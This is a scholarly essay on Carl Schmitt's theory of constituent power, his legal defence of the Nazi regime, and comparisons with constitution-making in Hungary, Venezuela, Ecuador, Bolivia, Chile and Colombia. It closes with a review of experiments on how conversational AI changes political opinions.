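In *Legality and Legitimacy*, finished in July 1932, Schmitt asked why 49 per cent of voters should obey a law that the other 51 per cent want. He answered that in a parliamentary system they can accept it because they have an equal chance of winning next time. Without that chance, a majority could close off the legal route it had taken to power and outlaw everyone else as criminals.

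But a party can win power fairly and then stop its rivals from doing the same. Somebody has to judge beforehand which parties would do this, and in practice the party in office does. It has other advantages, which Schmitt called premiums on the legal possession of power. It interprets vague terms such as "public security", its orders count as lawful until a court finds otherwise, and people must obey them in the meantime. Schmitt concluded that a constitution that is neutral towards every political aim, as Anschütz took Weimar's to be, is also neutral about its own destruction. He wanted Germans to give up this neutrality and defend the constitution's substance, which he now located in its second part, on basic rights and duties.

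In *The Expendable Kronjurist*, Bendersky (1979) reads the book as a warning that Nazis or Communists might destroy the constitution legally. In 1932 Schmitt was advising the circle around General Kurt von Schleicher, who hoped to keep Hitler out of power by governing through the President. Investigators for the SS, the Nazi Party's elite guard, later reported that Schmitt had devised the equal-chance argument specifically to block their party. They were trying to ruin him, so their claim is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with his work for Schleicher's circle.

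In "The 1933 'Break' in Carl Schmitt's Theory" (1969), Ingeborg Maus, a left-wing German political theorist, notes that Schmitt wanted parliament to pass only general laws, while an executive free of parliamentary control dealt with particular cases, including economic ones. In her view, he was protecting property owners from Social Democrats and trade unions. These readings are compatible, because Schmitt could oppose both a Nazi majority and a socialist one for the sake of presidential rule. The book could therefore be anti-Nazi without defending parliamentary democracy.

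The equal-chance argument also ruled out only a hostile party's use of the amendment procedure. In Schmitt's theory, the people themselves could still abolish the constitution whenever they liked. A Nazi state would therefore be legitimate if it came from the people but not if it came from a vote under Article 76, so judging its legitimacy required telling the two apart.

### The Enabling Act as a provisional constitution

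On 5 March 1933, a week after the government had suspended basic rights, the Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote. The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act on 23 March. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats. The Act let the cabinet pass laws that departed from the constitution, though the President's rights were to remain unaffected, according to the translation in Stanislaus State's *Nazi Enabling Act*. Under Article 5, in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act*, the law would lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet took over.

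By the standards of *Constitutional Theory*, the Enabling Act could not be an amendment, because parliamentary legislation was one of the five fundamental decisions and the Reichstag had no power to give it away. The act was therefore either void or part of a revolution. Many jurists avoided the choice by speaking of a "legal revolution", a phrase that Mehring, Schmitt's biographer, calls somewhat ambiguous and traces to an article by Heinrich Triepel. Schmitt was more candid, writing at once that the act marked the victory of the national revolution. Later that year he called it the revolution's provisional constitution.

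This was accurate as a description, and his theory helped him see it. But a revolution by a party is not a decision by the people, so he needed evidence that the people had decided. In *State, Movement, People*, published late in 1933, he cited the March election. He wrote that, from a legal point of view, it had really been a plebiscite in which the German people recognized Hitler as their leader, and that the Reichstag had only carried out their will. More than half the voters had chosen other parties, and Schmitt did not ask whether the opposition had had an equal chance. He had accepted for years that elections were imperfect signs of public opinion and that no procedure could bind the people, and this allowed him to treat a minority's vote as the nation's.

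Schmitt applied the new reading immediately. On 1 April, Papen called him in to help draft a law that placed governors appointed by the national government over the Länder. In 1928, Schmitt had counted the federal structure among the constitution's fundamental decisions, but if the Germans had now founded a new order, that decision no longer protected the Länder.

### Joining the party

Schmitt's Nazi Party membership dates from 1 May 1933. His number was 2,098,860, and Bendersky estimates that almost a million of the people who joined before him had done so since January. Hermann Göring made him a Prussian state councillor in July. In October he took a chair at the University of Berlin, and in November he became head of the university teachers' group in the Nazi lawyers' league.

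Meanwhile, the regime was dismissing Jewish and left-wing professors. At Cologne, where Schmitt had just begun teaching, his colleagues signed an appeal on behalf of Kelsen, who was losing his post there. Schmitt refused to sign and called the appeal ridiculous in his diary.

### What changed between 1928 and 1933

*State, Movement, People*, collected in Schmitt's *Gesammelte Schriften 1933–1936*, divides the political order into three parts. The state, meaning the civil service and the army, is the static one. The movement, meaning the Nazi Party, leads the other two. The people live "unpolitically" under the protection of decisions that others make. The table below compares this with his 1928 theory.

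| | *Constitutional Theory* (1928) | *State, Movement, People* (1933) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The people, who keep their constituent power | Hitler and the party |
| What makes citizens alike | Nation, faith, virtue or class, depending on the case | Race |
| Leader and people | A mixture of identity and representation | Direct unity of leader and followers |
| How the people assent | Acclamation, with public opinion as its modern form | The March election, read as a plebiscite, and then loyalty |

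In 1933 Schmitt still held that a political order rests on a decision and not on a norm, and he still attributed the founding to the people. But in his 1928 theory the people remained above the constitution and could overturn it, whereas now they had no further role after the founding. Some Nazi writers thought this gave the people too little, because Hitler had said that the people came first and the party and state second. They found Schmitt's scheme insufficiently *völkisch*, the Nazi word for what belongs to a people by blood.

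Schmitt also kept the requirement of sameness, but he replaced *Gleichartigkeit*, likeness in general, with *Artgleichheit*, which in his usage meant likeness of race. He now wrote that a person belongs to a people and a race down to the smallest fibres of the brain. *Constitutional Theory* is dedicated to his friend Fritz Eisler, a German Jew who died in the First World War. That book's account of nationality stressed a shared history and the will to share it, which made Eisler as German as anyone. Schmitt's 1933 account excluded him by race, whatever he had wanted or done, and officials could determine who belonged by looking up people's grandparents.

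Schmitt's account of leadership departs furthest from the earlier book. In 1928 he had insisted that every state needs some representation, because a people is never simply present as a unity. Now he said that Hitler did not represent the Germans. He rejected the old images of a ruler as a shepherd, a helmsman or a rider, because each puts a distance between the ruler and the ruled. He wrote that leadership was a matter of "immediate present" and "real presence", and that racial sameness kept it from becoming arbitrary. This removed a possible ground for criticism, because in his new account a leader is one with his people by blood and can't lose that unity, whereas a representative can lose people's belief and so stop representing them, as Schmitt thought parliament had done.

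Schmitt's account of acclamation changed least, because he had never said how to verify it. The main change was that he no longer described any way for the people to say no.

### The killings of June 1934

From 30 June to 2 July 1934, Hitler had stormtrooper leaders killed, along with conservatives and old enemies. Schleicher and his wife were among the dead. Hitler told the Reichstag that 77 people had been killed, but Vagts (2012) reports in *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency* that later research found two or three times as many. On 3 July, the cabinet passed a law declaring the measures lawful as emergency defence of the state.

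Schmitt defended the killings on 1 August in "The Führer Protects the Law", an article in the law journal he edited. A true leader, he wrote, is always also a judge, and Hitler's action "was true judging". He argued that all law comes from a people's right to live, and that in the gravest danger the leader applies that right directly. He rejected the argument that Hitler had broken the law to save the state, as a commissarial dictator might, and that the cabinet had excused him afterwards, because it implied that the killings needed excusing.

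In Schmitt's earlier work, an emergency measure suspended the law but did not become law. That distinction at least let a jurist ask when the emergency was over and whether the measures had gone too far. If the leader, as supreme judge, makes an act just by doing it, neither question makes sense.

Bendersky says in Schmitt's defence that Schmitt condoned only the action against the stormtroopers and objected to the supposedly unauthorized murder of Schleicher. Schmitt's article does call for strict punishment of "special actions" that Hitler had not authorized. But it does not mention Schleicher, whose killing Hitler had already defended before the Reichstag. Schmitt added that in doubtful cases the courts could not decide which killings had been authorized, so the only limit he set on the violence was whether Hitler said he had authorized it.

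Schmitt may have been afraid. Schleicher had been his patron, and Schmitt later said that only Göring had saved him. Vagts notes that the murders had ended by the time the article appeared, so Schmitt no longer had reason to fear them. Even if fear might explain why he wrote at all, it does not explain the argument he made. Vagts counts the article among Schmitt's basic teachings on emergency power, though he finds it unclear whether Schmitt was justifying an emergency measure or saying that law no longer mattered.

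### Concrete orders and the purge of legal scholarship

Also in 1934, Schmitt published *On the Three Types of Juristic Thought*, in which he gave up pure decisionism. He now argued that law comes from "concrete orders", such as the family, the church, the army and the civil service, rather than from norms or decisions alone, and that each order has its own standards of what is right. Officers, for instance, know from army life what they owe their men, without needing a statute.

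Bendersky sees this as a conservative's attempt to protect such institutions from party control. Maus calls it decisionism in a new form, because someone still has to say what the order of the German people requires. Her reading fits the legal consequences better. Schmitt wrote approvingly that judges could change the whole legal system through vague clauses such as "good faith" and "good morals", without anyone altering a statute. In labour law, official wage orders replaced contracts between unions and employers, which he described as workers and management serving a common enterprise. Bendersky concedes that the institutions had no guarantee against Hitler once Schmitt had recognized him as sovereign.

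In 1935 Schmitt praised the Nuremberg Laws as a "constitution of freedom". The laws took citizenship from German Jews and forbade them to marry other Germans. In October 1936 he held a conference on Jewish influence in legal scholarship. He opened it with a line from *Mein Kampf*, proposed a bibliography of Jewish authors, and wanted anyone who quoted one of them to add the word "Jewish".

This did not protect him. *Deutsche Briefe*, an émigré journal co-founded by his former friend Waldemar Gurian, had been reminding the Nazis of Schmitt's Jewish friends and his earlier opposition to their party. The SS concluded that he had organized the conference to rehabilitate himself. On 2 December he wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offering his help against Judaism, but the SS newspaper attacked him the next day and again a week later. He lost his party posts because Nazis doubted his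 sincerity, not because he had found anything illegitimate in their rule. Göring stopped the public campaign, and Schmitt kept his professorship and his title until 1945.

### Opportunist or believer?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Bendersky and George Schwab among those who explain Schmitt's conduct by ambition and opportunism and deny that he had an ideological affinity with National Socialism. In the 1979 article, Bendersky is more careful and gives equal weight to Schmitt's belief that he could provide the new regime with a conservative constitution. Bendersky's best evidence is that Schmitt changed sides so late and so abruptly.

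Schmitt's diaries, which Bendersky could not use in 1979, contradict part of this account. Bendersky, who relied partly on interviews with Schmitt, wrote that Hitler's appointment deeply disappointed Schmitt, but in his diary entry for 30 January 1933 Schmitt described himself as "excited, happy, pleased". Bendersky also found no trace of antisemitism in Schmitt's writings or friendships before he joined the party, but the diaries are full of it for years beforehand. They also express contempt for Hitler, so they do not show that Schmitt was secretly a Nazi, but they make it hard to believe that his antisemitism after 1933 was only a pretence.

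Bendersky's explanation also relies more on Schmitt's theory than the word "opportunism" suggests. Schmitt later said that he owed obedience to whoever could protect him, and that he could transfer that obedience once the Weimar system no longer protected him. This is close to the view in *Constitutional Theory* that political power has value because it exists. A career-minded jurist with a different theory would have had to explain away the change of allegiance, but Schmitt could present it as consistent with his own.

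Dyzenhaus goes further and argues that Schmitt's own work committed him to welcoming Hitler, whatever his private misgivings. Hitler had named the enemy, claimed to embody a united people and won its acclaim. The argument is convincing only if the acclaim was genuine. In 1928 Schmitt had written that a hundred slavish people produce no free will (p. 280), and he could have applied that remark to a country where the police were arresting the opposition. His theory allowed him to welcome Hitler without requiring it.

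Scheuerman (2020) takes this more moderate view in the second edition of *The End of Law*. He argues that Schmitt's theory did not make the Nazi turn necessary but helps explain its attraction. Schmitt had long argued that general rules cannot settle particular cases. The Nazis offered him a chance to build a legal order that no longer depended on them, and in 1933 he proposed that judges of the same race would decide alike. The problem was real, but racial sameness could not solve it, because shared ancestry does not make judges more likely to agree about a contract.

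The historian Raphael Gross, in *Carl Schmitt and the Jews*, argues that antisemitism underlies all of Schmitt's thought. Scheuerman agrees that Schmitt publicly adopted biological antisemitism after 1933, but he thinks Schmitt sometimes asked good questions and then gave the worst answers. Gross explains Schmitt's motives better. But the distinction between constituent and constituted power cannot depend on antisemitism, because Sieyès had drawn it without any antisemitic motive and judges in India have used much the same distinction.

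Other scholars see a break in Schmitt's thought. Suuronen (2020), in *Mobilizing the Western tradition for present politics*, traces his changing treatment of Roman law, which he had used favourably before 1933, and dates the "Nazification" of his thought to the spring of that year. The Nazi programme demanded that German law replace Roman law, which suggests that he changed his position to fit the party's. Maus argues against a break. She holds that Schmitt's legal constructions changed but their social function, protecting economic power from democratic control, stayed the same, and she cites a speech he gave to leading industrialists in November 1932. Her account explains his hostility to parliament and unions much better than his turn to race, which employers did not need. In a later introduction, she also finds his flexible idea of law in the practice of West Germany's Constitutional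 Court. If she is right, the idea can serve very different states and did not lead to Nazism in particular.

Benjamin Schupmann defends Schmitt's Weimar writings but not Schmitt himself. In 3:AM Magazine's *Carl Schmitt and Democratic Cannibalism*, he says that Schmitt used his reputation to legitimize the early Nazi regime, for "despicable political ends". But he thinks a democracy can learn from the earlier work how to protect its basic commitments from a hostile majority. Germany's Basic Law supports him to some extent, since it limits amendments and allows the Constitutional Court to ban parties. Constituent power is a harder problem for Schupmann, because Schmitt placed it above all such limits. In *Schmitt’s Democratic Dialectic*, Busk stresses that Schmitt had described as early as 1923 how a minority can rule in the name of the people's true will. Making the Weimar theory safe for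 liberal democracy requires adding rights that even the people may not abolish, and Schmitt's theory of constituent power has no place for them.

### What a consistent decisionist could have objected

Schmitt's career, vanity, fear and hatred of Jews are facts about him rather than his theory. The theory is at fault where it left him, or would leave a more honest jurist, with no grounds for objecting to Hitler. It gave such a jurist almost no grounds for objecting to the content of Nazi rule, because it allowed a people to choose any form of state and to exclude anyone it considered foreign.

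Schmitt could still have objected that nobody had shown that the Germans had decided for Hitler. He could also have objected that a sovereign dictatorship is supposed to end in a new constitution, which Hitler never produced. The regime instead renewed its "provisional constitution", the Enabling Act, in 1937, 1939 and 1943. By 1937, a follower of the 1928 theory could have said that the dictator had not done the job for which the people had supposedly appointed him. But Schmitt had set no deadline and named nobody who could enforce one.

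Jurists with other theories did not reliably behave better. Triepel, who was not a decisionist, also wrote of a legal revolution. Anschütz's positivism gave him even fewer grounds than Schmitt had for calling an effective regime illegitimate. But in March 1933 he asked to retire early from his chair at Heidelberg because he did not feel he could teach the new constitutional law with conviction. Later that year Heidelberg offered Schmitt a chair in constitutional law, but he chose Berlin.

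## Does bypassing procedure give the people more say? Hungary and Latin America

Schmitt read the German election of March 1933 as a people's decision to found a new order. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's incoming prime minister, made a similar claim about the 2010 Hungarian election, which, unlike the German one, was free. His party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote and, because the electoral system rewarded the largest party, 68 per cent of the seats. As Sadurski (2026) recalls in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Orbán called the result a "revolution at the voting booths" and took it as a mandate to remake the constitution. In Latin America, presidents and protesters had already appealed directly to the people, bypassing existing institutions.

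Such appeals can give citizens a say that those institutions deny them, but they can also give a leader control of the institutions. To tell which has happened, it helps to know who framed the question, who counted the answers, whether opponents could campaign, and whether those who gained power could later lose it.

### Hungary's Fundamental Law

In June 2010 the new parliament declared that Hungarians had founded a "System of National Cooperation" by voting, and the government had the declaration hung in public buildings. But Fidesz had not campaigned for a new constitution.

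Under Hungary's old constitution, two-thirds of parliament could amend the text, but a rule added in 1995 required four-fifths to agree on how to prepare a new constitution. In July 2010 Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal that rule. Schmitt had argued that the Reichstag could not use its amending power to loosen the conditions for amendment.

Fidesz introduced its draft on 14 March 2011, and parliament passed it on 18 April. According to D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011), 262 members voted for it and 44 against, with one abstention. The Socialists and a green party boycotted both the drafting and the vote. The Council of Europe's *Hungary* notes that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council on constitutional law, had already criticized the tight timetable and the lack of dialogue with the opposition. There was no referendum, and the new Fundamental Law did not allow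 voters to amend it by referendum.

The Fundamental Law also made it harder for future governments to change policy. It placed about 35 policy areas, including parts of tax and family policy, under "cardinal laws" that only a two-thirds majority could change. Jakab and Sonnevend (2013), in *Continuity with Deficiencies*, warned of a constitutional crisis whenever a government lacked that majority. Parliament soon barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of amendments, so Fidesz could override an unwelcome ruling by amending the text, as *The complacency of legality* points out. A new electoral law then helped the party keep two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with about 45 per cent of the vote.

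### Questions by post

Instead of a referendum on the Fundamental Law, the government held a "national consultation". In early 2011 it posted a questionnaire with twelve questions to about eight million voters, and fewer than a million replied. The replies had some influence, since Fidesz dropped the idea of giving parents extra votes on behalf of their children after most respondents opposed it. But the draft had not yet been published, so voters could not use the consultation to reject it.

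Orbán's government held many more of these consultations. It wrote the questions, chose the timing and counted the replies. In 2015 it asked whether people agreed with the government that money should go to Hungarian families rather than to immigration. In 2025 it reported that it had received about 2.3 million replies to a consultation on Ukraine's entry into the European Union, and that 95 per cent of them opposed it. People who disliked a consultation mostly threw the form away, so the results show little about the views of those who didn't reply.

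Schmitt would have objected that people answered alone, as they would with the voting device he imagined in every home (p. 274). Orbán could reply that people did not answer in isolation, because the government publicized the questions on billboards and in broadcasts. But that means the government supplied both the questions and most of the public argument for one answer.

A real referendum was harder to control. In October 2016 Orbán asked voters to reject the European Union's refugee quotas. About 98 per cent of valid votes were for rejection, but many opponents stayed at home or spoiled their ballots, and only about 41 per cent of the electorate cast a valid vote. The Fundamental Law required more than half, so the referendum was void. Orbán still cited the result as a mandate to amend the constitution, but his amendment failed that November because he had temporarily lost his two-thirds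 majority.

### How Schmittian was Orbán's system?

The Hungarian constitutional lawyer Gábor Halmai uses Schmitt's ideas to interpret Hungarian politics after 2010. In 2019 László Kövér, the speaker of parliament, called checks and balances "nonsense", and Halmai sees Schmitt's hostility to divided power in the remark. His main evidence comes from the pandemic, when parliament passed a statute in March 2020 that let the government rule by decree with no fixed end date. Under the Fundamental Law, however, emergency decrees lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament extended them. Halmai compares the statute with Hitler's Enabling Act and thinks it served a claim to sovereign dictatorship.

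The danger in this comparison is real, because parliament had given away its control over emergency decrees. But parliament could still repeal the statute, and it did so that June. The government later found other grounds for emergency powers. Halmai mostly shows that Orbán acted as Schmitt would have expected, not that he had learned to do so from Schmitt.

Fidesz's legal method was closer to Anschütz's than to Schmitt's, since it treated the whole constitution as something two-thirds of parliament could replace. Schmitt would have required a decision by the people, which Fidesz claimed to have by calling its election victory a revolution at the ballot box. But if an election fought over jobs, taxes and an unpopular government can count as a vote for a new constitution, then any large election victory can count as one.

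### What changed in April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats with 53 or 54 per cent of the vote. Sadurski points out that Fidesz had won almost the same share of votes and seats in 2022. Turnout rose from 69.6 to 79 per cent. The International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) found that the playing field was not level, because the ruling party benefited from state resources, but that candidates could campaign freely and officials ran the election professionally. Orbán left office, and his opponents were able to win the landslide they needed to change the constitution he had made.

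Tisza then used the same majority against its predecessor. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past service, which prevents Orbán from returning to the post. On 13 July it passed the 17th amendment, which removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, and ended the terms of four constitutional judges under an age limit of 70. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026) compares this limit to the one Fidesz used in 2011 to force out senior judges. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), a twelve-year limit on service in parliament will bar 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again.

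The government gave the public five days to comment on the amendment. To justify removing Sulyok, it cited little more than an "extraordinary authorisation by the voters". Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, quote this phrase and object that it is vague, although they think there was a case for removing him. Tisza had a better claim to a mandate than Fidesz had in 2010. The three also note that Tisza's programme promised a new constitution, and Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) says its manifesto included Sulyok's removal. But Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, thinks Tisza did not campaign for constitutional reform and that Magyar raised it only at his closing rally.

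Some of the changes also reduced the majority's power. Constitutional judges again elect their own president and can review tax and budget laws, and fewer subjects need a two-thirds vote. This is an important difference from 2011, when Fidesz used its majority to bind its successors. But Gizińska fairly warns that any future government with two-thirds of the seats can now cite Sulyok's removal as a precedent.

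The Fundamental Law itself remains in force. On 4 December the government published a bill on how to prepare its replacement. Citizens can comment until 15 January 2027, and Magyar expects the whole process to take about a year. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, lists who would nominate the 40 members of an advisory body:

- ten by the governing party's parliamentary group;
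- six by the opposition groups in parliament;
- four by parties without seats;
- seven by civil organizations concerned with the rule of law;
- ten by law faculties and research institutions;
- one each by the bar association, the National Judicial Council and the chief prosecutor.

The governing party would thus nominate only a quarter of the members. But the political scientist Gábor Török points out in *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026) that the body would have no power to decide anything and the government would write the final text. In September, 444's opinion piece *Itt van kilenc lépés* (2026) had asked whether Tisza would offer real involvement or another empty consultation. It proposed an assembly of randomly selected citizens, which the bill does not include.

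Voters would have the last word in a referendum, and Bódog's *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet* (2026) reports that Magyar has acknowledged the process might therefore fail. Magyar Nemzet's *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026) argues that the opposition could make the referendum invalid under the present rules. April's results support this. If the 38 per cent of voters who chose Fidesz stayed at home and all the others voted again, turnout would be about 49 per cent, just short of the half required. Tisza could lower the threshold, but it would then be changing the rules of the vote that is supposed to authorize its constitution.

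### Venezuela in 1999 and 2017

Hugo Chávez promised Venezuelans a constituent assembly before they elected him president in December 1998. The 1961 constitution did not provide for one, but on 19 January 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that voters could decide in a referendum whether to call one. The judges relied on a statute that allowed referendums on matters of special national importance, and on the people's constituent power. They left it unclear whether an assembly could meet unless the constitution was amended first.

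Chávez issued his referendum decree on 2 February, the day he took office. It first asked voters to let him set the rules for electing the assembly. After further rulings, voters could see those rules before the vote, and the court struck out a phrase giving the assembly unlimited, "original" power. On 25 April, 88 per cent voted yes, but fewer than 38 per cent of the electorate took part.

The electoral rules then gave Chávez's side more than 120 of the 131 seats for about two-thirds of the vote. Voters could choose several individual candidates, and those with the most votes won, with no seats reserved for losing parties. Chávez's supporters received lists of whom to choose, while his opponents scattered their votes over hundreds of candidates. In August the assembly claimed the power to dismiss judges and curtailed the elected Congress's powers. The Supreme Court yielded, and its president,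 Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered.

In December 72 per cent of voters approved the new constitution, and again fewer than half the electorate voted. An electoral council chosen before Chávez came to power ran all three votes, and opponents could campaign, so there is little reason to doubt the results. The constitution gave citizens new powers, including the right to recall a president halfway through his term. They used it in 2004, but Chávez won the recall vote. In 2007 they narrowly rejected his proposal to remove presidential term limits. He accepted defeat, then won a second vote on term limits in 2009.

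So for several years Venezuelans could refuse their president, but that changed under his successor, Nicolás Maduro. The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in December 2015, but courts loyal to the government blocked its laws, and the authorities stopped a recall vote in 2016. In May 2017 Maduro called another constituent assembly, this time without asking voters whether they wanted one. Each municipality received at least one seat whatever its population, which favoured the countryside, and about a third of the seats went to groups such as workers, students and pensioners.

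The opposition boycotted the election. Officials announced more than eight million votes, but Smartmatic, the company that supplied the voting machines, said the figure was at least a million too high. The assembly assumed the power to legislate in parliament's place and sat until the end of 2020 without producing a constitution. Maduro had used the idea of constituent power to bypass a parliament that the people had elected.

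### Ecuador and Bolivia

Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in January 2007 with no members of his party in Congress. Voters had good reasons to distrust Congress, since three elected presidents had left office early in the previous decade. When the majority in Congress tried to stop a referendum on a constituent assembly, the electoral tribunal dismissed 57 of the 100 deputies. The Constitutional Tribunal later ordered most of them reinstated, but substitutes had taken their seats, and Congress replaced the tribunal's judges.

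The referendum produced a clearer result than Venezuela's, with about 82 per cent in favour on a turnout of around 70 per cent. Correa's movement won 80 of the assembly's 130 seats, enough to pass the text without its rivals. Working groups heard thousands of citizens' proposals, and indigenous organizations helped secure rights for nature and the recognition of Ecuador as a plurinational state, one made up of several peoples. But the assembly's president, Alberto Acosta, wanted more time for debate and gave up his post under pressure from Correa a month before the deadline. In September 2008 about 64 per cent of voters approved the constitution.

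In Bolivia, President Evo Morales had to bargain because his party won 137 of 255 seats in the assembly elected in 2006, short of the two-thirds it needed, and its opponents controlled the Senate and several regional governments. The two sides argued for months about voting rules. In November 2007, after clashes in which three people died, the governing party approved an outline of the new constitution in a military college with most of the opposition absent.

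Bolivia might then have followed Venezuela, but Congress renegotiated the draft constitution in October 2008 and changed more than a hundred articles. Morales agreed to stand only once more. About 61 per cent of voters approved the revised text in January 2009, on a turnout of 90 per cent. The bargain gave opponents some say over rules they would have to live under, though purists could complain that party leaders had rewritten the people's assembly's draft.

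The term limit did not bind Morales for long. The constitutional court let him run again in 2014, and after voters refused to relax the limit in 2016, the court ruled that he could run anyway. He resigned in 2019 after an election that observers called seriously flawed. His party returned to power in 2020 and lost it peacefully in 2025. In Ecuador, Correa's majority abolished term limits in 2015, but he did not run in 2017, and voters restored the limits in 2018.

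### Voters who refused

Chile offers the clearest evidence that people may want a new constitution but not the one they are offered. After mass protests in 2019, the parties agreed on a procedure, and in October 2020 78 per cent of voters chose to replace Pinochet's constitution. Only about 43 per cent voted in the election for the convention that drafted the new one. The left and independents did so well that the right won less than a third of the seats, too few to block anything. In September 2022, when voting was compulsory, turnout was some 86 per cent, about twice that of the convention election, and 62 per cent of voters rejected the draft.

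Chileans then elected a second drafting body, which the right controlled as firmly as the left had controlled the first. In December 2023 about 56 per cent of voters rejected its draft too. Both majorities had been large enough to ignore their rivals and had misjudged what voters would accept. Chile kept the constitution its voters had chosen to replace, though heavily amended.

President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador had a similar experience. He was re-elected in April 2025 with about 56 per cent of the vote, and in September he tried to call a referendum on a new constituent assembly without the Constitutional Court's review. The court stopped him, and he submitted the question properly. On 16 November more than 60 per cent voted no. If he had treated his re-election as a mandate for a new constitution, as Orbán did in 2010, he would have misjudged what voters wanted.

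Colombia shows that breaking the rules need not favour a leader. In 1990 only Congress could amend the constitution. Students asked voters to add an unofficial ballot paper demanding a constituent assembly, and the Supreme Court later allowed one, citing the people's constituent power. Only about a quarter of the electorate voted in the assembly election that December, but no party won a majority, and former guerrillas of the M-19 movement sat alongside Liberals and Conservatives. The assembly created the Constitutional Court, which in 2010 stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term.

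Colombia's 1991 constitution requires Congress to pass a law before voters decide on a new constituent assembly, and at least a third of the whole electorate must vote yes. Venezuela's referendum of April 1999 would narrowly have missed that threshold. President Gustavo Petro complained that Congress was blocking his reforms, and in 2025 he campaigned for an assembly. His supporters set out to collect signatures, but his term ended in August 2026 with no assembly elected.

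| Case | Who framed the question | Who counted | Could opponents campaign? | Could the winners later lose power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia 1990–91 | Students, then the president and parties | Existing electoral authority | Yes | Yes |
| Venezuela 1999 | President, with changes by the court | Council chosen before Chávez | Yes | At first; hardly after 2015 |
| Ecuador 2007–08 | President, then an assembly his movement controlled | Tribunal nominated by parties | Yes, against heavy state advertising | Yes |
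| Bolivia 2006–09 | Assembly and Congress, after bargaining | Independent electoral court | Yes, amid violence | Yes, with difficulty |
| Hungary 2011 | Government | Government (consultation only) | Yes, but no referendum | Yes, in 2026 |
| Venezuela 2017 | President | Council loyal to him | Repression and a boycott | No |
| Chile 2022 and 2023 | Elected drafting bodies | Independent electoral service | Yes | Yes |
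| Ecuador 2025 | President, after court review | National Electoral Council | Yes | He lost the vote |

### Landau and the defenders of the assemblies

David Landau, an American constitutional lawyer, argued in "Abusive Constitutionalism" (2013) that leaders can now escape democratic control without a coup. They can amend or replace the constitution, often legally and with popular support, to make the state much less democratic. Hungary and Venezuela are among his main cases. In "Constitution-Making Gone Wrong" (2013), he compared Venezuela with Bolivia and concluded that the first aim of constitution-making should be to prevent one group from writing the rules alone. He therefore distrusts the idea that an assembly may do anything because the people elected it.

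The Spanish jurists Roberto Viciano Pastor and Rubén Martínez Dalmau, who advised several of these assemblies, see them as a democratic advance. Elites wrote most earlier Latin American constitutions without asking voters to approve them. In Bolivia, those elites had governed an indigenous majority that had little part in making any constitution. If Congress alone had controlled the process, the people it had failed would have needed its permission to replace it. Colón-Ríos makes a related argument for letting citizens bypass the legislature.

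Colombia and the start of the process in Bolivia support these defenders' argument. But that argument is about who takes part in making a constitution, whereas Landau is mainly concerned with what its makers can do afterwards. Venezuelans voted three times in 1999 but could not stop a second assembly eighteen years later. Landau's concept has a weakness too, because whether a change is abusive depends on how democratic the country becomes, which people can often judge only years later. His warning about unilateral change is easier to apply. By that test, Tisza's 17th amendment also looks bad, though it removed some of the obstacles Fidesz had put in the way of later majorities.

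Studies comparing many constitutions partly support both sides. Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi studied 138 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011 and found that public participation helped democracy most when it came early, while people were still deciding how to proceed. A referendum at the end did much less. Gabriel Negretto and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer, using data from 1900 to 2015, found that new constitutions improved liberal democracy when political elites with different supporters had to agree on them, though the effect was strongest in the early years after adoption. For Hungary, both findings suggest that it matters less whether Magyar wins his referendum than whether people who voted against him can change the draft before the vote.

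## What AI can do to public opinion and to a people's cohesion

In 2011 Hungary's government posted its citizens a questionnaire, but most never replied, and the government could not argue with each of them about the answers. An AI system can hold a separate conversation with every citizen. Whoever controls it can also use it to pose as thousands of citizens, shape what people write, steer their discussions and search their messages for signs of dissent.

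The evidence for these powers is uneven. Large randomized experiments show that AI can change individual opinions. Researchers have shown that AI can imitate members of the public well enough to pass as real respondents in surveys, but they have not shown that such imitations change a country's public opinion. Evidence that AI makes people more alike comes mostly from small studies of writing. The best evidence that AI suppresses protest concerns China's use of facial recognition before today's chatbots existed.

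### Changing minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Many participants may have only become less sure of their view without changing sides.

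In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its sample was far smaller. The two studies agree more closely about tailoring messages to the individual, which many people had feared most. In the British study, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point.

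Facts helped much more. The models were most persuasive when told to supply evidence, and the more checkable claims they made, the further opinion moved. But under these instructions only 62 per cent of the March 2025 model's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and an honest system might persuade people about as well.

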